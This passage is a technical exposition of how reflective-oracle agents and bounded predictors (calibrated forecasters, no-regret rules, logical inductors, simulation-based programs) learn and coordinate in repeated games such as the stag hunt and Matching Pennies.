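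The grain of truth can fail when the opponent's play lies outside the learner's class. Suppose a matcher in repeated Matching Pennies uses O₁ to forecast the mismatcher's moves. Its forecast dominates its class, so it gives any sequence of moves in the class at least some fixed fraction of that sequence's true probability. Suppose also that the mismatcher plays tails whenever the matcher's forecast of heads is above 1/2, and heads otherwise. Each move it plays then has a forecast probability of at most 1/2, so the forecast gives the first n moves a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. This eventually falls below any fixed fraction, so the mismatcher's sequence can't be in the matcher's class. But every measure is computable with some reflective oracle, so a machine with a suitable oracle O₂ can play this sequence.

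If the matcher cares only about the current round, it loses every round in which its forecast is not exactly even, and it never learns to do better. A mismatcher limited to O₁ could not keep winning this way. It could ask O₁ whether the forecast is above 1/2, but its strategy would then be in the matcher's class. Each round with an uneven forecast would at least double the ratio of the moves' probability under the mismatcher's real strategy to their probability under the matcher's forecasts, and dominance bounds that ratio. With probability 1, all but finitely many forecasts would therefore be exactly 1/2, where O₁'s answers are random.

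An opponent can beat the matcher without being designed to exploit it. If O₂ also contains all the information in O₁, the matcher's strategy is computable with O₂. A Bayesian mismatcher with a dominant forecast over its own class then has a grain of truth, so it learns to predict the matcher and beat it. The matcher may not have a grain of truth about the mismatcher.

If both oracles make exactly the same strategies computable, both players still have a grain of truth, even if the two tables differ. Wyeth and colleagues state their convergence theorem for a single oracle, but the argument requires only that each player's forecast dominate the other's actual strategy. Learning therefore requires only a shared class of strategies, even if the oracles select different equilibria in one-shot games.

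### Learning part of an opponent's behaviour

An opponent whose full strategy lies outside the learner's class may still follow rules the learner can describe. Kusum studies this kind of partial knowledge for a predictor that dominates every measure computable with one reflective oracle. The paper does not apply its results to games, so applying them to hunters and matchers here is an inference.

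An incomplete model, in the form Kusum uses, gives computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1 after each history. Many processes may satisfy the same bounds, including some that no machine with the oracle can compute. Let dₜ be the distance between the predictor's forecast and the permitted interval at step t, or zero if the forecast is inside it. Kusum proves that, for every process satisfying the bounds,

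2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. The sum is finite, so the forecasts approach the permitted intervals with probability 1.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version that replaces any forecast outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The corrected version is computable from the original's forecasts, so it belongs to the class that the original dominates. Its total advantage over the original in log loss therefore has a fixed limit. Each correction of size d gains at least 2d² on average, which limits the expected sum of the squared corrections. The theorem covers all computable bounds at once, so the predictor does not need to be given the correct ones.

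Suppose a hunter's partner consults O₂ in ways that O₁ can't reproduce, but always hunts the stag with probability at least 0.8. The hunter's forecasts approach the interval from 0.8 to 1, so they eventually stay above 3/4 and the hunter goes after the stag too, even though it never learns its partner's strategy. If the partner's probability of hunting the stag were instead bounded between 0.6 and 0.9, the forecasts could settle on either side of 3/4, and the theorem would not determine what the hunter does.

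The wait could be long. A forecast below 3/4 misses the interval by more than 0.05. If K + C is 100 bits, the theorem limits the expected number of days with such a forecast to about 13,900, or 38 years of daily hunting.

When the two bounds are equal at some steps and impose no constraint at others, the theorem becomes a result about selected bits. If a partner hunts the stag every seventh day and behaves unpredictably in between, the forecast for every seventh day converges to certainty. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction, which weights computable hypotheses by simplicity, can fail at such tasks. In their example, every even bit copies the one before it, and an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits. The ordinary predictor never becomes reliably confident about the even bits, though a normalised version does. Kusum's result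 covers this kind of adversary, which is useful in games because opponents may have good reason to behave that way. An extension covers events over the next m steps, such as a partner hunting the stag at least five times in the coming week.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if it forecasts probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7 infinitely often, the long-run frequency of 1s on those occasions is also between 0.6 and 0.7. The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range, so the weight changes continuously with the forecast. The proof again uses a rival predictor. If the forecasts were persistently too low in some range, a rival that raised them slightly there would gain on the predictor without limit, which would contradict dominance.

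Calibration alone does not protect the matcher from the mismatcher, who does the opposite of the matcher's forecast. If the forecast of heads were above 0.6 infinitely often, the mismatcher would play tails each time, and the predictor would not be calibrated. The same holds for any fixed distance from 1/2 in either direction, so calibrated forecasts converge to 1/2, and heads comes up half the time in the long run. The matcher still loses every round in which the forecast differs even slightly from 1/2, because it always plays the side with the higher forecast probability.

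The matcher can fix this by responding gradually. Suppose that when its forecast of heads is p, it flips its own coin and plays heads with probability g, where g rises continuously from 0 to 1 as p increases and equals 1/2 when p is 1/2. Kusum's theorem lets us use g and 1 − g as weights. Over many rounds, the matcher's average winnings then approach the average of

1/2 + 2(g − 1/2)(p − 1/2).

The two brackets never have opposite signs, so this is never below 1/2. The matcher therefore gets at least its equilibrium payoff in the long run against any opponent, whatever oracle the opponent uses. Always tossing a fair coin would guarantee the same minimum, but the gradual matcher also wins almost every round against an opponent it learns to predict with near certainty.

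## What bounded versions would have to guarantee

The gradual matcher gets its forecasts from a predictor that consults a reflective oracle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no reflective oracle is computable, so a real program would need a bounded analogue, meaning a predictor that approximates a reflective oracle with finite computing resources.

The papers that introduced reflective oracles don't include a bounded version. Fallenstein and colleagues treat the perfect reasoner as a first approximation to real agents, whose time and memory are limited. In a 2015 talk on reflective AIXI, they concluded that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. Such a system can have a program's full source code and still not know its output, because it has no time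 to run the program.

The limit-computable oracle helps a little because, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it gives reflective AIXI an anytime algorithm, which can return its current guess whenever it is interrupted. Nobody has shown that ordinary AIXI has such an algorithm. But the error of reflective AIXI's guesses has no known bound, and the same paper describes the agent's unlimited need for computation as a serious limitation.

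Adding a time limit doesn't work either. A predictor that runs every 20-bit program for 1,000 steps needs about a billion steps, so none of those programs has time to run a copy of the predictor. A reflective oracle lets an agent look up the action probabilities of a far more elaborate agent, but a bounded predictor has to estimate the results of computations longer than any it can carry out.

### Four candidate guarantees

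There is no agreed list of what a bounded analogue should guarantee, but the behaviour of agents with shared and separate oracles suggests some candidates. Suppose two agents with separately built predictors play a long series of games, and each chooses the action with the higher predicted payoff. We could ask for any of the following:

- accurate mutual prediction, meaning that the errors in each predictor's forecasts of the other agent tend to zero;
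- agreement, meaning that the two predictors give nearly equal probabilities for each agent's actions;
- approximate equilibrium, meaning that for every ε > 0, the agents eventually play an ε-Nash equilibrium;
- a payoff floor, meaning that each agent's average payoff is eventually no more than ε below what it could have secured whatever the other did.

Accurate prediction is the strongest of these guarantees. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each agent has two actions, a forecast that is wrong by at most η makes the estimated payoff of each action wrong by at most η. A best reply to the forecast then falls short of the best available payoff by at most 2η, so the agents play a 2η-Nash equilibrium. Their forecasts also agree, at least about actions that both agents predict accurately. Accurate prediction also guarantees the payoff floor, because an agent in an ε-Nash equilibrium gets at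 least what it could secure by itself, less ε.

Agreement between predictors does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions. In Matching Pennies, suppose both predictors assign probability 0.6 to each player choosing heads. The matcher then plays heads and the mismatcher plays tails, so the shared prediction is wrong about both players.

The floor matters most when the other guarantees fail, but in a single game it can rule out better outcomes. A stag hunter can secure 3/4 by catching a hare. If it hunts the stag with probability p, it gets only 3(1 − p)/4 when its partner catches a hare, so under a strict floor it can never hunt the stag. A floor on the average over many rounds is much less restrictive, since the hunter can risk some bad rounds while it learns about its partner.

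### Forecasts from past play

The simplest bounded predictors use only the players' past actions, without any information about programs. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2004) shows how players can approach equilibrium with such predictors if they all use the same forecast.

In each round, a deterministic rule uses the history of play to produce a joint forecast of everyone's actions. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random to a nearby point on a grid, then plays a best reply to the rounded forecast. With a grid of hundredths, for example, a player rounds 0.8606 to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. The rule is weakly calibrated, which means its errors average out when we weight the rounds by any smooth function of the forecast. Ordinary calibration sorts forecasts into sharp categories, and no deterministic rule can achieve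 it against every opponent.

The resulting frequencies of joint actions converge to mixtures of approximate Nash equilibria, and in most rounds the forecast is close to a single approximate equilibrium. To see why, let π(f) be the distribution of joint actions in rounds when the forecast is f. The players round independently, so their actions are independent. Weak calibration requires forecasts to match what happens, so any forecast the rule uses often must nearly satisfy f = π(f). If f = π(f) exactly, each player is making best replies to forecasts within ε of the others' real behaviour, which makes f a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. These players have to find such a fixed point, rather than starting at one as a reflective oracle does.

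The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players find. Kakade and Foster allow play to jump between equilibria infinitely often, so two stag hunters could hunt stags together for months, then switch to hares. They regard this as a natural way to handle the coordination problem, because it doesn't force the players into any particular equilibrium and everyone can see which one they are playing. Each player can calculate the forecast from the history, so nobody has to announce it. But the players need the same forecasting rule, which partly replaces the shared oracle.

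With separate calibrated forecasts, the guarantee is weaker. Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that the long-run frequencies of play then converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The two drivers from the earlier example show how players can be calibrated without being in a Nash equilibrium. They get 6 each if both swerve, 2 and 7 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Suppose they repeat this three-day cycle:

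| Day | Driver 1's forecast that driver 2 swerves | Driver 1's action | Driver 2's forecast that driver 1 swerves | Driver 2's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | swerve | 1/2 | swerve |
| 2 | 1/2 | swerve | 1 | go straight |
| 3 | 1 | go straight | 1/2 | swerve |

Every action is a best reply to that day's forecast, and both drivers are perfectly calibrated. When driver 1 forecasts 1/2, driver 2 swerves on half of those days, and when driver 1 forecasts 1, driver 2 always swerves. Yet on the first day either driver would have gained by going straight, and their total average payoff of 10 is more than any mixture of Nash equilibria gives them. Neither driver notices the cycle, because calibration only requires each forecast to match how often the event happens on the days with that forecast. A predictor that learned the cycle would be more accurate, and the drivers would then abandon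 the cycle.

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) compares these results and attributes the stronger one to deterministic forecasting. A deterministic forecaster can stay smoothly calibrated even if everyone learns the forecast before acting, but a randomised forecaster loses its guarantee if the players see the number it drew. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives a version that needs only finite memory and keeps the players close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds.

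### Learning without knowing the other's payoffs

These procedures are uncoupled, meaning that each player's behaviour doesn't depend directly on the other players' payoffs. According to Kakade and Foster, Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule in a certain class of continuous-time dynamics converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the equilibrium is unique. Players in that class adjust their mixed strategies without the detailed record of past play that a calibrated forecaster keeps, so the two results are compatible.

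Matching Pennies shows why the task is hard. When the matcher's payoff for matching on heads rose to 1.02 in the earlier example, the reflective oracle adjusted the mismatcher's play at once. An uncoupled mismatcher can learn of such a change only from how the matcher plays. Agents that read each other's source code are not uncoupled in this sense, but they must predict programs they can't run.

The payoff floor is much easier to achieve. A player's regret is the amount by which its total payoff falls short of what the best single action would have earned, and a no-regret rule makes the average regret tend to zero against any opponent. One standard rule gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the payoff it would have earned, then chooses actions in proportion to their weights. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, we can tune it so that the expected regret over T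 rounds is at most

√(T ln 2 / 2).

Over 365 days this is about 11.2, or 0.031 per day. Catching hares every day would have earned 0.75 per day, so a stag hunter using the rule averages at least 0.719. This holds whether the partner uses another oracle, a calibrated forecast, or no forecast. The guarantee limits the damage from bad predictions but doesn't make them accurate. If all players use a stronger rule that also removes regret about replacing any one action with another, the frequencies of play again approach correlated equilibria.

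### Answers with limited precision

Random rounding also changes how players respond near a tie. Suppose forecasts are rounded to hundredths, and a player is indifferent at 0.50, where it plays tails, but prefers heads at 0.51. Its probability of playing heads then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the unrounded forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.51. We can build the same behaviour into a bounded oracle that estimates probabilities with limited precision.

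Suppose the answer to a query (E, 1/2) is 1 with probability 0 when P(E = 1) is below 1/2 − δ, and with probability 1 when it is above 1/2 + δ. In between, let the probability of the answer 1 be

(P(E = 1) − 1/2 + δ)/(2δ).

A small δ means high precision. In the stag hunt, P(E = 1) = s/2 + 1/8, where s is the partner's probability of hunting the stag. Each hunter is more likely to hunt the stag when its partner is, so both must have the same s in any consistent solution. Solving for s gives:

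| Precision | Consistent values of s |
|---|---|
| 0 < δ < 1/8 | 0, (3 − 8δ)/(4 − 16δ) and 1 |
| δ = 1/8 | 0 and 1 |
| 1/8 < δ ≤ 3/8 | 0 |
| 3/8 < δ ≤ 1/2 | (8δ − 3)/(16δ − 4) |

When δ is near zero, the middle solution in the top row is close to the mixed equilibrium, 3/4. As δ increases, the solution rises and merges with s = 1 at δ = 1/8. Beyond that point, the hunters can't both hunt the stag reliably. Even if the partner always hunts the stag, P(E = 1) is only 5/8, so the hunter sometimes goes after a hare because the oracle is imprecise. This makes the stag less attractive to the partner, and the probabilities of hunting the stag fall until both hunters always catch hares.

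The hare solution tolerates more imprecision because its margin is larger. If the partner always catches hares, P(E = 1) is 1/8, which is 3/8 below the threshold. The stag solution has a margin of only 1/8. Each margin is half of what a hunter loses by deviating from that equilibrium, and risk dominance compares these losses. Limited precision therefore favours the risk-dominant equilibrium here, even though both hunters share the same imprecise oracle and neither doubts which oracle its partner has.

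The imprecision also causes each agent a small expected loss. If one action is better by D, where D is less than 2δ, the agent takes the worse action with probability 1/2 − D/(4δ). Its expected loss is D/2 − D²/(4δ), which is largest when D = δ. So an agent with two actions never loses more than δ/4, and every consistent solution is a (δ/4)-Nash equilibrium.

Unlike an exact reflective oracle, this one has a fixed answer probability at ties, so it must return 1 with probability 1/2 on the fair-coin query (C, 1/2). More than one probability is still possible when an answer makes itself true. For example, the machine M = O(M, 1/2) can output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 for every δ below 1/2.

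Economists know a similar model as quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Its players make random errors in comparing payoffs, take better actions more often than worse ones, and correctly anticipate each other's errors. The linear rule corresponds to an error in the payoff difference that is equally likely to take any value from −2δ to 2δ. The most common version uses a smooth curve instead:

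s = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(s − 3/4))),

where λ measures how accurately the hunters compare payoffs. At λ = 0 they ignore payoffs and hunt the stag half the time. As λ increases, the solution that starts there falls steadily towards s = 0. Two other solutions appear when λ reaches about 14.4, and one of them approaches s = 1. Players whose accuracy improved gradually would therefore be likely to end up with hares, but players who were already accurate could coordinate on either.

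### The cost of finding consistent answers

Even a small game can take a lot of computation to solve if it has many actions. Computer scientists place problems like finding a Nash equilibrium in PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist. The model problem for this class uses a finite network of one-way paths, in which each point has at most one way in and one way out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because the path can't continue forever or return to its start. But a short program can describe a network with exponentially many points, so following the path may take exponentially long.

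Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, cite a stronger result about approximation: if a randomised algorithm could find an ε-Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in time polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε, then randomised algorithms could solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists don't expect.

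The same difficulty applies to finite sets of queries. If two players each have d actions, we can write them as agents that compare their actions in turn. This gives a closed set of d(d − 1) queries, one per player for each pair of actions. With the imprecise oracle above, the agents lose at most δ/4 on each comparison, or (d − 1)δ/4 in total. A method that found consistent answers for all such sets in time polynomial in d and 1/δ could therefore find approximate equilibria equally fast. Reducing the precision doesn't avoid the hardness result unless we accept errors large compared with 1/d.

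Hazan and Kakade prove that good calibrated forecasts are hard to compute for the same reason. They run a weakly calibrated forecaster on a simulated game. In each round, the players respond to the forecast with smoothed best replies, which are averages of their best replies to all nearby forecasts, and the forecaster uses the result to make its next forecast. After enough rounds, the smoothed replies to a randomly chosen forecast are probably an approximate Nash equilibrium. So a forecaster that reached high accuracy in polynomial total time could be used to solve PPAD problems too. This agrees with Kakade and Foster's estimate of their convergence time, whose constants grow exponentially with the number of players and actions.

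These worst-case results rule out a bounded analogue that is fast, precise and able to handle every game. Stag hunts and other games with a few actions remain easy to solve.

### Oracles with a time limit

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, proposes a computable version that has to answer correctly only about short-running programs. Covering all polynomial-time programs, as the obvious definition does, is already too much for a computable oracle. Suppose a program takes a number n, simulates some long computation for n steps, and, if the computation hasn't finished, queries the oracle about itself with 2ⁿ in place of n. Each run takes time polynomial in its own n, but n grows from 10 to 1,024 and then to a number with more than 300 digits. Through a chain of correct answers, the program could learn the result of any computation that halts.

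The proposed solution fixes a limit at the start and applies it to the running time and query length of every program in the chain. Only finitely many queries are then short enough to matter, and a consistent set of answers should exist for the same reason that finite games have equilibria. The oracle may answer arbitrarily about programs that exceed the limit. A commenter objected that the existence proof isn't yet rigorous, though they expected it to work.

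Agents within the limit would predict each other as well as agents with a full reflective oracle do. But someone still has to compute the answers, which can take far longer than the limit allows the agents. The hunters' queries would still have three consistent solutions, so the algorithm that computes the table would determine whether they hunt the stag or the hare.

### Predictors that reason about programs

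A logical inductor is a more ambitious bounded predictor. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a program that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about what other programs output, and revises these probabilities each day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one, and the inductor's task is to predict them in advance.

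The definition of a logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents is a probability of 0.6. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, the price of a sentence can't move back and forth between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could keep buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses this argument to explain why every price converges. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and provable sentences have a limiting price of $1.

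Logical inductors also handle self-reference much as reflective oracles do. Suppose there is a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders buy it if the price is lower, since it is then true, and sell it if the price is higher, since it is then false. Over a series of such sentences, one for each day, the prices converge to 50 cents. Trades must change continuously with prices, so a fixed-point argument shows that suitable prices exist each day, and the algorithm can approximate them closely enough.

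Two different inductors can both meet this definition. They may disagree forever about a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute, just as two reflective oracles may complete the same machine differently. They agree in the limit about any particular action, because the program that produces it halts and both inductors eventually see a proof of what it did. But agents have to act on the prices available when they play, and the proof may arrive only after that.

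Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that inductors learn patterns before the individual proofs arrive, provided a polynomial-time program can generate the pattern. Applying this to games is an inference from their theorems. Suppose two stag hunters with different inductors play every day, and each hunts the stag when its inductor's price for "my partner hunts the stag today" is above 75 cents. If one hunter always chose the same animal, the other would learn this and eventually choose it too. The hunters therefore can't miscoordinate forever in any pattern simple enough for their inductors to learn. The inductors would come to agree on the pattern, but their early prices would determine whether it was stags or hares.

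Matching Pennies is harder because neither player can settle into a simple pattern. If a polynomial-time program could generate the matcher's moves, the mismatcher would learn the pattern and start playing the opposite. These replies would also form a simple pattern, so the matcher would learn them and change its moves. Inductors learn to assign about 10% to each possible digit far along in π if no fast program can predict those digits better. Similarly, both players' forecasts might approach 1/2 if each player's moves looked random to the other. But the definition doesn't guarantee this for separate inductors, and an inductor whose traders had enough time to run the other inductor could predict the other player and win.

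If both players ran the same inductor and saw the same proofs on the same days, their prices would always be equal, so the prices would be another public forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees have poor bounds on how long they take to apply. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, so a designer would have to specify how agents should act on the prices.

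### Simulations that stop at random

Programs can sometimes coordinate without a general method of prediction. In a program equilibrium, players submit programs that receive each other's source code, and no player can gain by submitting a different program. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld describes an early example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by replacing its copy. But if two people write their programs separately, even an extra space in one makes both defect.

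Oesterheld's own work uses simulation instead. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that action. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations has probability ε of stopping at each level. With ε = 0.05, the average chain has 20 levels. When it stops, the last program cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start, so both always cooperate.

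This is an equilibrium in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. An opponent who cooperates with probability p makes the program cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and so gets

2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is less than 1/2, the opponent does best by always cooperating. The programs need not be identical, and each depends on the other's behaviour rather than on how its code is written. Researchers value this robustness but, as Oesterheld tells Filan, they usually leave it informal rather than defining it as a solution concept.

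Random stopping works because each program copies a single run of its opponent. An agent that maximised its expected payoff would have to estimate the opponent's probabilities, which takes more than one run. If each simulation that didn't stop at random started just two more, new simulations would tend to start faster than old ones ended. With ε = 0.05, the process would have only about a 5% chance of ever finishing. Random stopping therefore avoids the infinite regress for agents that copy, but it isn't a general replacement for the oracle for agents that maximise.

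Many equilibria also remain. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by submitting a different program. In the stag hunt, two copying programs that start with the stag always hunt it together, but two programs that always catch hares are also in equilibrium.

Separately written copying programs can even do worse than hunters who ignore each other. Suppose each hunter's program stops with probability 0.05, and when it stops, the first program chooses the stag and the second chooses a hare. Each hunter's action depends on which program ends its chain, so the first hunter hunts the stag about 51% of the time and the second about 49%. Their choices are independent, and their average payoffs are about 0.62 and 0.63, although either would get 0.75 by always catching a hare.
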